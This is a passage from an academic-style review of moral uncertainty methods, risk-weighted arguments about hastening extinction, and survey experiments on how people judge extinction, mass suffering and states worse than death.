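Greaves and Ord accept that this kind of result can be absurd. For example, a tiny credence that it is wonderful to set cats on fire for fun should not determine what anyone does, however much value the act would have if that were true. But they think that, given the state of the debate, an honest inquirer should have a combined credence of at least about 1% in the total and critical-level views. Acting on a 1% chance is more like insuring a house than giving money to a stranger who promises astronomical rewards.

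Greaves and Ord find it harder to defend the method's most extreme implication. Any nonzero credence in critical-level views leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, with lives barely above the effective critical level. They suggest that the right response may be to change how the method treats tiny probabilities of enormous stakes, while keeping it for ordinary cases.

### Giving theories an equal say

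If two theories have no common scale, one option is to impose one that gives each theory influence in proportion to our credence in it. Ted Lockhart proposed making the gap between the best and worst options equal on every theory. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours theories that sort nearly all actions into two groups. For example, an absolutist might treat a lie as one of the worst possible acts. Lockhart's scale would then make the lie as bad as the worst outcome on a utilitarian theory, such as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony, so even a tiny credence in absolutism could rule out lying to a murderer.

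They recommend variance normalisation instead. For each theory, we subtract the mean score from every option's score and divide the result by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. We then weight each option's new scores by our credence in each theory and add them up.

Suppose someone has 40% credence in the total view and 60% in the average view. At the exchange rate of 100, expected moral value ranks lock-in well above extinction. Variance normalisation reverses the order if these are the only two options. Each theory then gives +1 to the outcome it prefers and −1 to the other, so the result depends only on which theory has more credence, not on the size of the locked-in population. Mogensen notes that neither theory can swamp the other in a choice between two options, because the method gives them equal stakes.

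The order reverses again if we normalise over all six outcomes in the worked example. The gap between lock-in and extinction is then 0.53 standard deviations on the total view and 0.24 on the average view. Lock-in ranks higher if credence in the total view is above about 31%, which it is for this person. A larger locked-in population lowers the threshold, but never much below 9%.

| Method | Which ranks higher, with 40% credence in the total view? |
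|---|---|
| Expected moral value, exchange rate of 100 | Lock-in |
| Variance normalisation over two outcomes | Extinction |
| Variance normalisation over six outcomes | Lock-in |

Adding the four extra outcomes reverses the order of lock-in and extinction, although nothing about either has changed. MacAskill and colleagues still prefer to normalise over the available options because this is easier to apply. That may be reasonable for decisions, but the order of two catastrophes should not depend on which others are on the list.

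Voting methods avoid the problem of scale by ignoring the size of the gaps between outcomes. Under the Borda rule, an outcome gets one point for each outcome it beats, and we weight the points by credence. Over the six outcomes, lock-in gets 3 points on the total view and 1 on the average view, while extinction gets 1 and 2. For the person with 40% credence in the total view, this gives lock-in 1.8 points and extinction 1.6. MacAskill and colleagues think the rule suits theories that only rank outcomes. If theories also specify the size of the gaps, the rule discards useful information.

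In Bostrom and Ord's moral parliament, each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain before they vote. With 40 delegates for the total view and 60 for the average view, a straight majority vote between the two outcomes would put extinction higher. If the delegates had to settle several questions, or if the minority had some chance of winning a vote, a group might concede this pair in exchange for support on a question it cared about more. The ranking would then depend on the agenda and the bargaining rules.

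### Weighting bad outcomes more heavily

Even someone who is certain which moral theory is correct doesn't know how the future will turn out. Extinction may look like a fixed result and survival like a gamble, so how a person ranks them can depend on how much weight they give to the worst possibilities.

Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, weights each outcome by where it comes in the order from worst to best as well as by its probability. If the possible values from worst to best are *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the formula is:

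*REU* = *v*<sub>1</sub> + Σ *R*(chance of getting at least *v<sub>j</sub>*) × (*v<sub>j</sub>* − *v*<sub>*j*−1</sub>)

We start with the value of the worst outcome, then add the improvement from each outcome to the next better one. We weight each improvement by a function *R* of the chance of doing at least that well. If *R*(*x*) = *x*, the result is ordinary expected value. If *R*(*x*) = *x<sup>k</sup>* and *k* is greater than 1, possible improvements count for less, so bad outcomes have more influence.

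In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) describes Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She is sure to see 49 at one nature reserve and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. The gamble has an expected value of 50, but if *k* is 1.5, its risk-weighted value is about 35. Choosing the certain 49 seems rational.

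### The case for hastening extinction

Pettigrew applies the same reasoning to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future and make it go well. The model has four possible futures, with value measured in years of extraordinarily happy human life. The last two columns show how much each future contributes to the value of the status quo, in trillions of such years:

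| Future | Value | Assumed probability | Contribution at *k* = 1 | Contribution at *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 100,000 | +100 | +0.32 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10<sup>11</sup> | About 99% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>4</sup> | 1% | About 0 | About 0 |
| Long and miserable | −10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 10 million | −1 | −1.5 |
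| **Sum** | | | **+99.1** | **−1.1** |

Under ordinary expected value, the happy future gets 100 times as much weight as the miserable one, because it is 100 times as likely. At *k* = 1.5, the weight on the happy future falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable future rises by half. The miserable future then has almost five times as much weight as the happy one, and the gamble is worse than certain extinction.

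Pettigrew then imagines two charities. The Happy Future Fund reduces the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. A donation to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion happy years in expectation. For a donor with *k* = 1.5 and the same values and probabilities, the Quiet End Foundation is the best choice and the Happy Future Fund is the worst.

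Pettigrew offers this as a challenge to longtermist reasoning, not as advice to donors, and is undecided about what to conclude. The result holds under large changes in the probability of extinction but is more sensitive to how good the best future would be. If art, science and other achievements tripled the value of the happy future, the Happy Future Fund would come out ahead at *k* = 1.5, but not at *k* = 1.6.

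Attitudes to risk can also change how lock-in compares with extinction. Suppose nobody knows what values a regime will entrench, and there is a 70% chance that its 1,000 billion subjects live at +5 and a 30% chance that they live at −5. The expected score is +2,000, the same as for lock-in in the worked example. The risk-weighted score is about +857 at *k* = 1.5, but −100 at *k* = 2, which is below extinction's −12. This reverses the ranking of the two prospects, but doesn't make either version of the regime better or worse once people know which one they have.

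### Whose attitude to risk counts

Pettigrew argues that even people who are comfortable with risk should consider the attitudes of those they choose for. In his example, a mountain guide reaches a dangerous stretch with seven other climbers on the rope. All eight want to reach the summit and fear injury to the same degree, but three are cautious enough to prefer turning back. Pettigrew thinks the guide should turn back, and concludes that the attitudes of more cautious people deserve extra weight. Since most people dislike risk, and future people probably will too, even a risk-neutral donor might have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

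Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should count unless we act as their representatives. They explain the climbing case by a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. That duty also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without first finding out how cautious the patient is.

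They add that the approach breaks down when our choices affect who will exist. Suppose a couple could have a child now, who would grow up cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life. Or they could wait and have a different child, who would grow up to love risk and be sure of a satisfactory life. The cautious child's attitude to risk would favour waiting, and the other child's would favour having a child now, so whichever option the couple chose, the approach would imply that they should have chosen the other.

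Mogensen reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Buchak argues that people who don't know the attitudes to risk of those they affect should choose as cautiously as is reasonable. Mogensen describes a lottery in which two cautious people both prefer an option that is certain to give them less welfare in total. Respecting their attitudes means giving them the option they prefer, so we would have to work out each person's risk-weighted prospects and add them up. But someone who may never be born has no defined welfare in the futures where they don't exist, and so has no such prospects to add. Applying caution to the total welfare of the future avoids this problem, but that caution no longer follows from respect for anyone's attitude.

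These objections are strong, but they only undermine the inference that we should choose cautiously because other people are cautious. Pettigrew's original argument still applies to anyone who is themselves cautious about total welfare.

### Whether extinction is the safe choice

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that even a very cautious person should not try to hasten extinction. It would be better to work against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming, because moving probability from a miserable future to a mediocre or happy one is better than moving it to extinction, whatever a person's attitude to risk. Humanity is also very unlikely to die out by choice, and the realistic means of extinction include war, engineered pathogens and reckless AI development, all of which could leave survivors in a worse world. This is a good practical reply,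 but it does not change the ranking, because a cautious person whose only choice was between Pettigrew's gamble and painless extinction would still prefer extinction.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede that risk aversion weakens a common reason for delaying extinction, that humanity could use the time to prevent disasters elsewhere. In their example, civilisations on two planets have a 70% chance of becoming utopias, worth +100 each, and a 30% chance of becoming dystopias, worth −100 each. Both planets always share the same fate. At *k* = 2, neither gamble is worth taking. Humanity could end itself now or wait for a technology that has an even chance of allowing it to end the other civilisation too. Waiting scores worse than ending now (−15.5 against −2), even though it might remove a gamble that the cautious person considers unacceptable. They leave open whether this is a good enough reason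 to reject the theory.

Mogensen questions whether extinction is the safe option. Pettigrew's model assigns extinction a fixed value close to zero, but AI successors could make it much better or worse. Human values are easier to predict than those of an unknown successor, so a risk-averse person could have reason to prefer human survival.

Life elsewhere in the universe also affects the ranking, because risk-weighted value depends on the whole range of possible totals. Mogensen adds a crude guess about such life to Pettigrew's figures: a 60% chance that there is none, a 20% chance that it contributes +10<sup>25</sup>, and a 20% chance that it contributes −10<sup>25</sup>. Extinction on Earth is then also a gamble, since the total could still be extremely good or extremely bad. With that much background uncertainty, a cautious person's preferences about Earth move close to those of someone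 who maximises expected value. Extinction is better than survival once *k* is above about 1.38 if the background is ignored, but survival is better even at *k* = 21 if it is included.

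## Experiments on how bad people think extinction is

Methods for combining moral theories only help people who know how confident they are in each one. Most people have never compared the total view with the average view, but they have opinions about extinction, which psychologists have begun to measure. In the main experiments, psychologists ask about extinction in general and do not name AI as the cause.

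### Whether extinction is bad

Most people call extinction bad, but the size of the majority depends on which answers the researchers offer. When Schubert and colleagues gave 183 Americans a choice between "bad" and "not bad", 78% chose "bad". Coleman and colleagues added a neutral option and asked about extinction within the next 100 years. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% chose "bad", 21% to 27% chose "neither good nor bad", and 7% to 9% chose "good".

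One of the American samples, with 251 people, also rated extinction on a seven-point scale from "not bad at all" to "extremely bad". 66% had called extinction bad, but 74% rated it above the midpoint, so at least 19 people who had not called it bad then gave it a rating in the upper part of the scale. The scale also didn't let people say that extinction would be good, since the lowest rating was "not bad at all".

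PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026) describes research by Billet and colleagues, who found that beliefs about the end of the world differ in several ways, including whether people see the end as good or bad. Some people who welcome the end of humanity may expect something better to follow, while others may think nature would be better off without humans.

Coleman and colleagues also asked why extinction would be bad. Participants most strongly endorsed three reasons: all human progress would be lost, people would have failed in a duty to protect future generations, and those who died would feel pain. Most pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused a great deal of suffering. They thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered both bad. This fits both further-loss views and the simpler view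 that even a painless death harms the person who dies.

Expectations about the future seem to matter too. In the survey by Schubert and colleagues, people who expected a better future also thought extinction would be worse, and the correlation was fairly strong (0.51). The belief that adding a happy person makes the world better had a correlation of only 0.22 with thinking extinction would be worse, although this belief separates the total view from its main rivals. So two people may disagree about extinction mostly because one of them is more optimistic.

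### Testing Parfit's comparison

Schubert and colleagues then tested Parfit's comparison. They replaced the nuclear wars with an unspecified catastrophe, and "peace" with "no catastrophe" because "peace" has pleasant associations. They set the death toll of the smaller catastrophe at 80% so that participants would find it easier to believe humanity could recover.

Only participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and everyone dying as worst were asked whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying or between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad". For someone who counts only deaths, the second difference is a quarter the size of the first.

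The main sample was 1,251 British participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to complete surveys. Each person saw one of five versions, chosen at random. The control version described only the three outcomes. In another version, the catastrophe killed zebras, which the researchers chose because their extinction would have little effect on people. In the sterilisation version, 80% or 100% of people lost the ability to have children, but nobody died.

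The other two versions drew attention to the future. One added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and explained that humanity could recover and have a long future unless everyone died. The utopia version said that survivors would eventually build a world without war, crime or sadness, which would last a very long time.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. In the table, the percentages for "uniquely bad" include only people who gave the expected order.

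| Version | Expected order, UK | Uniquely bad, UK | Expected order, US | Uniquely bad, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 83% | 23% | 88% | 19% |
| Zebras | 90% | 44% | 92% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 83% | 47% | 92% | 29% |
| Long-term reminder | 78% | 50% | 83% | 39% |
| Utopia | 87% | 77% | 90% | 67% |

The control results support Parfit's prediction about how most people would answer. Schubert and colleagues partly attribute them to sympathy for the victims. Nearly as many people die in the smaller catastrophe as in extinction, so anyone who focuses on the deaths will see the two as similarly bad. Replacing the human victims with zebras, or the deaths with sterilisation, weakens that focus, and more participants then found extinction uniquely bad.

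The sterilisation result did not clearly replicate in the United States. The figure there was ten percentage points above the control figure, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.059), compared with 23 points in Britain. The other three effects appeared in both countries.

### A stable order with unstable gaps

In every version shown to the general public, at least 78% of people put the three outcomes in the same order. The share who found extinction uniquely bad ranged from 19% to 77%. The order therefore held up well across versions, but judgments of how far apart the outcomes are did not. A campaigner could cite the control version to argue that the public sees little special about extinction, or the utopia version to argue the opposite.

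Not all of this variation is a framing effect, because some versions changed the outcomes as well as the wording. Someone can reasonably think that losing a utopia is worse than losing a mediocre future without changing their values. The long-term reminder came closest to changing only the framing. In the talk *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert (2018) explained that the reminder only highlighted conclusions people could have drawn for themselves. It still raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States.

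Even the reminder was not entirely neutral, because it told people that recovery was possible, which some readers of the control version may have doubted. Participants may also have taken an instruction to consider the long term as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted. If so, many ignored it, since about half of the British participants and 60% of the Americans still thought the smaller catastrophe accounted for the greater difference.

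The utopia version does not show how people would judge the loss of a future that was merely good. Schubert called it "a very strong manipulation" and was not sure that as many people would find extinction uniquely bad if the promised future were less impressive. He also mentioned an earlier study in which people expected the future to be slightly worse than the present, and suggested that this pessimism might be a main reason they do not see extinction as more important. He found this encouraging because people's expectations may be easier to change than a deep moral conviction.

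The agreement about order is also less impressive than it looks, because people who care about the victims and people who care about the future should give the same order. Everyone who dies in the smaller catastrophe also dies in extinction, and extinction takes away the future as well. Extinction and lock-in are much harder to compare, because extinction kills more people while lock-in could leave generations under a terrible regime. The experiment did not test whether people would agree about that comparison.

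### Students and people who work on existential risk

Schubert and colleagues also gave the control and utopia versions to 196 students at the University of Oxford. The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 37% in the control version to 77% in the utopia version, much as it did among the general public.

The students agreed less about the order, however. Only 66% gave the expected order in the control version, compared with 85% in the utopia version, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps some students thought a ruined world with a fifth of its population left would be worse than a world with nobody in it. The utopia version removes that worry because the world in it recovers fully. If so, even the order of these three outcomes depends on what people imagine happens to the survivors.

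The last sample was 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The researchers recruited them through social media groups and a newsletter about effective altruism. Over 90% ranked the outcomes in the same order as most of the public, but 86% of those who did so found extinction uniquely bad even in the control version, which didn't describe a wonderful future. In the utopia version, 95% did.

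Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may be an important reason why people devote themselves to preventing extinction. Joining these groups could also lead people to the judgement, because members are likely to come across Parfit's argument. In either case, the people most involved in this work rank the outcomes in almost the same order as the public does, but differ over the size of the gaps between them.

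### The limits of choosing between two gaps

Only people who gave the expected order answered the question about gaps, which left out 44 of the 257 British participants in the control group. If all 44 would have found extinction uniquely bad, the control figure would rise from 23% to 37%. If nobody left out of the reminder group would have found it uniquely bad, the reminder figure would fall from 50% to 39%, which is still higher. The same assumptions give 29% for the control group and 33% for the reminder group in the American sample. The exclusions therefore cannot account for the whole effect, although in the worst case they would leave only a small one.

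Schubert gives little weight to the unexpected rankings because online surveys always produce some answers that are hard to understand. In the zebra version, 8% to 10% of participants gave an unexpected order, which is a rough estimate of how common such answers are. The control version had higher rates, 12% in the United States and 17% in Britain, so some of those participants may have meant what they said. They could include people who thought extinction would be better than a world in ruins, a view that matters a great deal for comparing extinction with mass suffering.

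Asking people which of two gaps is larger also gives little information about how much larger it is. The ratio *r* from Parfit's case, the second gap divided by the first, would measure this. Someone finds extinction uniquely bad if *r* is greater than 1. A person with an *r* of 0.9 and one with an *r* of 0.01 give the same answer, although the second sees far less difference between the two catastrophes. If the reminder moved many people from 0.9 to 1.1, the percentages in the table would change a lot even though hardly anyone's view had changed much.

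A gamble could measure *r* directly. Researchers could ask people to choose between a catastrophe that is certain to kill 80% of humanity and a gamble that kills everyone with probability *q* and otherwise kills nobody. They would then adjust *q* until the person had no preference. For someone who maximises expected value:

*r* = (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

A person who counts only deaths would be indifferent at *q* = 80%, which gives an *r* of 0.25. A person who would accept no more than a 1% chance of extinction has an *r* of 99. The formula would overstate *r* for risk-averse people, who would turn down some gambles out of caution, so researchers would also need to measure attitudes to risk.

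The results also cannot be applied directly to AI. None of the outcomes involved disempowerment or lock-in, and Schubert said the team had not considered a version that emphasised suffering. The utopia version specified that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. This rules out AI successors preserving them, so the experiment cannot show whether successors would make extinction seem less bad.

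### From badness to priority

Coleman and colleagues asked why people who think extinction is bad and fairly likely don't want society to put its prevention first. They ran five studies with a total of 2,147 people in the United States and China. Chinese respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 15%, and their median threshold for making prevention the top priority was 40%, compared with 5% and 30% in the first American sample. The researchers had expected lower risk estimates in China, but neither difference was statistically significant. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a separate survey of 395 people, also found a median estimate of 5% over 100 years.

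A threshold of 30% is very high, because even a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today, not counting future generations. Respondents do not seem to have set it so high out of hopelessness, since 92% of the Americans who answered thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. The median respondent thought society spends 2% of global income on reducing the risk and ought to spend 11%.

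Schubert and colleagues found more support for preventing extinction when they asked whether funding work against it was more important than funding other areas of government, such as education and health care. The average answer was 5.43 on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers favoured work against extinction. In Coleman and colleagues' ranking of eight issues, extinction had a low average position, well behind health care and education, but people disagreed more about where to place it than about any other issue.

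### Arguments that left priorities unchanged

Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of persuading people to give extinction more priority. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. They said how likely that disaster would have to be for preventing it to become society's top priority, and then answered the same question about extinction. The researchers hoped the comparison would make the scale of extinction more vivid.

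The exercise more than halved the median threshold for extinction, from 20% to 9.5%. But it barely changed how participants then divided limited resources between preventing extinction and current problems such as homelessness. On a scale from −3 (strongly favouring current problems) to +3 (strongly favouring preventing extinction), the average was 0.54 without the exercise and 0.64 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

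The threshold may fall partly because people want to be consistent. Someone who has just set a threshold of 10% for one city can hardly set a higher one for the whole world. They might therefore lower their threshold for extinction without caring about extinction any more than before.

The other experiment, with 568 Americans, tested a 10-to-15-minute course on expected value. Participants learned to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences, and practised on examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands of people. Most (85%) answered at least two of the three practice questions correctly. The researchers then told participants to use the method in the rest of the survey.

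The course did not change participants' thresholds or priorities, but it lowered their estimates of the risk. The median estimate was 12% without the course and 5% with it. As a result, the share of people whose threshold was higher than their own estimate rose from 61% to 77%.

An earlier version of the paper, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, describes people's priorities as "relatively fixed and hard to change by reason-based interventions", but the control groups give some reason to doubt this. People who received no intervention scored +0.54 in the city experiment and −0.68 in the expected-value experiment, on nearly the same scale and only about two months apart. This difference is much larger than the effect of either intervention. It could reflect the earlier questions in each survey or differences between the participants, who were not randomly assigned between the two experiments.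 The results support the narrower conclusion that people do not seem to work out their priorities from the probabilities they give.

Concern for people alive today could explain why. Someone might consider extinction the worst possible outcome and still think society should help people who are homeless now. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge they did not examine such preferences closely. They also did not compare extinction with other global catastrophes, or test whether people answer differently when a survey names a single cause such as AI.

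### A preference for humanity to continue

Some people seem to want humanity to last, apart from how many people live or how happy they are. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues tested this in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* by asking participants to compare two possible histories, one with a million people alive at any time for 300,000 years and the other with a billion alive at any time for 300 years. Participants preferred the longer history, even though the total number of people and the amount of happiness were the same in both.

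The formulas of population ethics give both histories the same score, so they can't explain this preference. It fits better with the idea that humanity is worth conserving for its own sake. Another explanation is Scheffler's argument that people's projects depend on there being a future. Coleman and colleagues planned a follow-up study on whether people find more meaning in their own lives when they know that humanity will continue for a long time.

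This is preliminary evidence from a single study, presented in a poster. Participants may also have imagined that a smaller population would be less crowded or do less damage to nature, even though the researchers held happiness constant. The study also doesn't show what people want to continue. If an AI kept a million comfortable but powerless humans for 300,000 years, the species would survive, but anyone who wanted humanity to go on shaping its own history would be disappointed.

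### Games and polls since 2025

More recent experiments have looked at how people try to prevent extinction rather than how bad they think it would be. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (*Cognition*, 2025) asked 2,072 participants to divide resources among several risks. Humanity has to survive all of them, so the overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 50% chance of surviving another, its overall chance is 45%. Raising the 90% to 95% increases the overall chance to 47.5%, but raising the 50% to 55% increases it to 49.5%. Other things being equal, it is therefore better to work on the risk humanity is less likely to survive. Participants put too little into such risks, even when the researchers presented the problem in terms of survival.

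*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* found a similar mistake in a game with real money. Over 100 rounds, players faced a 2.5%, 5% or 10% risk of "extinction", which would cost them their whole bonus and stop them from earning more. Each £0.02 they spent in a round halved that round's risk. Compared with the best strategy, players spent too much on small risks and too little on larger ones, and they went extinct more often. Moral disagreement cannot explain these errors, because the game fixed what extinction would cost. People who neglect a large risk in real life may likewise be misjudging probabilities rather than expressing a view about how bad the outcome would be.

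Recent polls about AI show the same gap between expecting a catastrophe and prioritizing it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, of whom 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% of all voters considered extinction likely without naming AI. The title overstates the result, because people can care a great deal about an issue without ranking it in their top two.

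*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public event about AI risk at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer put the chance of catastrophe between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. The question also combined extinction with severe and permanent disempowerment, so the answers cannot show which of the two the audience thought was more likely or which it thought was worse.

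*The End of the World*, a project that the Oregon Research Institute began in May 2025, may provide better samples. The researchers plan nationally representative surveys and experiments on human extinction and the catastrophes that might cause it. They will also use focus groups and interviews, which could reveal what people picture when they answer survey questions about extinction.

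## Experiments on suffering and loss of control

Schubert and colleagues did not ask whether people would prefer extinction to a future full of misery, or to one that humans no longer control. Psychologists have begun to study judgements about miserable populations, and health economists have long asked whether some health states are worse than death. There is much less research on disempowerment and lock-in.

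### How much happiness outweighs suffering

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine experiments with a total of 5,776 participants. In one, they divided 474 Americans into two groups. The first group imagined a world in which some people constantly feel as if they are falling in love and the rest feel as if they are being tortured. They then said what percentage of people would have to be happy for it to be better for the world to exist than not. The average answer was about 76%, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one.

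That doesn't prove that people give suffering extra weight, because torture may be more intense than love. Another experiment, with 278 Americans, therefore used mild feelings and specified that the happiness and unhappiness were equally intense, so that anyone who had an hour of each would consider the two hours neutral overall. Among participants who judged a population, the average answer fell to 62%, or about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. The most common answer was 51%, which is what the total view implies.

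Giving suffering 1.6 times the weight of happiness would still leave limited mass suffering above extinction in the worked example. But a further experiment, with 356 Americans, suggests that people don't apply a fixed weight. It used a scale from −100 to +100, on which a very mild feeling is one point from neutral. The last column shows the share of happy people above which the total view would favour the world's existence:

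| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average answer | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme (+100) | Extreme (−100) | 72% | 50% |
| Mild (+1) | Mild (−1) | 65% | 50% |
| Mild (+1) | Extreme (−100) | 82% | 99% |
| Extreme (+100) | Mild (−1) | 62% | 1% |

Participants responded to intensity, but far less than the total view requires. They seem to have judged partly by how many people were happy or suffering. When happiness was mild and suffering extreme, they accepted a larger suffering minority than the total view allows. Someone who followed the average answer of 82% would accept a world in which 5% of people were in extreme misery, but not one in which 20% were.

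The wording of the question may also have inflated the averages. David Reinstein presents two evaluations of the research by outside experts, commissioned by The Unjournal, which evaluates published papers. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, suggests also asking how many people would have to be unhappy for the world to be "overall negative". If the average answer were also 62%, participants would be treating happiness and suffering alike and wanting a clear majority before they called a world good or bad. Until someone tries the reversed question, the ratio of 1.6 is weak evidence that people weigh suffering more heavily than happiness.

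### An empty world or a miserable one

An experiment with 369 Americans provides the most direct evidence on whether people prefer an empty world to a miserable one. Some imagined adding one person to an empty world, and others to a world of 10 billion people with neutral lives. They rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good.

| Person added | Empty world | World of 10 billion |
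|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy (+100) | 5.64 | 4.74 |
| Extremely unhappy (−100) | 2.38 | 3.14 |

On average, then, participants thought a world with one miserable inhabitant was worse than a world with nobody in it. They also thought adding a happy person improved the world about as much as adding an unhappy person worsened it. This conflicts with the procreation asymmetry, which treats adding a happy person as neutral. In an earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, only 15% of participants thought a future child's suffering, but not its happiness, was relevant to a couple's decision to have the child.

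The total view fits these answers better, but not perfectly. It implies that an extra person matters equally in a full world and an empty one, while participants thought the extra person mattered more in the empty world.

People may not firmly prefer an empty world to a miserable one either. In another experiment, participants named the ideal size for a civilisation whose members were all unhappy, and their median answer was 100, not zero. Caviola and colleagues suggest that some people may want humanity to continue for its own sake, which would fit Coleman and colleagues' finding that people prefer a longer human history. If so, some people might rank a miserable future above extinction even though they think each miserable life makes the world worse.

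People may also accept an outcome they would refuse to bring about. In a pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, 14 people considered a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. Nobody would press it, and all but one said no number of beneficiaries would be enough. Caviola and colleagues found in preliminary studies that people demanded a higher share of happiness when they had to press a button to create the population. Asking people about creating a future will therefore make suffering look worse than asking only how good the future is.

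### Many lives or better lives

On the total view, a larger happy population is always better, other things being equal. In an experiment with 789 Americans, some compared happy civilisations that differed only in size, and others compared unhappy ones. Those who judged happy civilisations preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to 10 billion. Among those who judged unhappy civilisations, the preference for fewer people became stronger as the numbers grew. The researchers told participants to assume there was no overcrowding or resource shortage, but some still mentioned overcrowding in their comments.

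Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* uses this difference to argue that ordinary views favour work to prevent futures with many miserable beings. The results do suggest that people care more about the size of a miserable population than about the size of a happy one. But participants compared two miserable civilisations with each other, not a miserable future with extinction.

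In many of the comparisons, participants gave more weight to how good people's lives were than to how many people there were. A group of 213 Americans was roughly indifferent between 1,000 people at +100 and 100,000 people at +70, but preferred the 1,000 people at +100 to a billion happy people at +50. People with these preferences would probably rank comfortable disempowerment above lock-in in the worked example, because fewer people live under it but their lives are much better. On the total view, lock-in ranks higher.

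Participants had trouble calculating total happiness. In a related experiment, only 47% recognised that 4,000 people at +60 have the same total happiness as 6,000 people at +40. The preference for better lives remained when the researchers excluded everyone who made such mistakes, so miscalculation alone doesn't explain it.

### States worse than death

Health economists usually give full health a value of 1 and death a value of 0. A state worse than death then has a negative value. They use several methods to find these values:

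| Method | Task | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off | Compare 10 years in the state with fewer years in full health | 6 healthy years are just as good | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 |
| Standard gamble | Compare the state for certain with a gamble between full health and immediate death | An 80% chance of full health is just enough | 0.8 |
| Rating scale | Mark the state and death on a line from 0 to 100 | The state is at 65 and death is at 30 | (65 − 30) ÷ (100 − 30) = 0.5 |
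| Discrete choice | Choose between pairs of states | 70% choose state A over state B | A is better than B, but both could be above or below 0 |

Each method can distort the answer. Time trade-off answers depend partly on how much someone values distant years, and standard gamble answers on how much they dislike risk. A rating scale doesn't require any sacrifice, so respondents have less reason to think hard about how far apart the outcomes are. Discrete choices are simple, but *Valuing health‐related quality of life* notes that they give only relative values, so researchers need a comparison with death to set the zero point.

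The first two tasks need a different form for states worse than death, because nobody can live for a negative number of years. In the procedure that *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* describes, respondents compare immediate death with 10 − *x* years in the state followed by *x* years in full health. If the two are equally good, the value of the state is:

−*x* ÷ (10 − *x*)

If someone thinks four years in the state followed by six healthy years is just as good as dying now, the state's value is −6 ÷ 4, or −1.5. The lowest possible value is −39, for someone who needs nine years and nine months of full health to make up for three months in the state.

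Researchers often rescale these scores so that none is below −1. A score of −1.5 becomes −0.6, and −39 becomes −0.975. The order of the states stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink greatly. If 95 people are in full health and 5 are in a state with a score of −39, their total is −100 with the original scores and about +90 with the rescaled ones. Using the rescaled scores to compare mass suffering with extinction would therefore make mass suffering look better before any ethical judgement had been made.

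*Time to tweak the TTO* adds that values from the two versions of the time trade-off may not belong on the same scale. The lead-time version avoids switching tasks by starting with healthy years that respondents can give up. For example, a respondent might judge ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state to be as good as six healthy years alone. The ten years in the state have then cancelled four healthy years, so the state's value is −4/10, or −0.4.

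### When the method or context changes the answer

Whether people value a health state as worse than death can depend on how researchers describe the patient's circumstances. *Does context matter?* compared health states described without context with the same states in a patient who had three months to live and limited support. With the added context, the share of states that people valued below death rose from 15.5% to 32.5% in Australia, from 5.3% to 14.7% in Ireland and from 12.2% to 24.6% in the UK. A short life expectancy and poor support are real reasons to judge a life differently, so this isn't purely a framing effect.

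The method also affects how many people rate a state as worse than death. In *Dealing with the health state 'dead' when using discrete choice experiments*, 54% of participants put at least one state below death in a lead-time trade-off, compared with about 49% in discrete choices. Even a careful method can put two terrible states in the wrong order. In the trade-off, a state with extreme anxiety or depression received a higher average value (−0.15) than an otherwise identical state with moderate anxiety or depression (−0.40).

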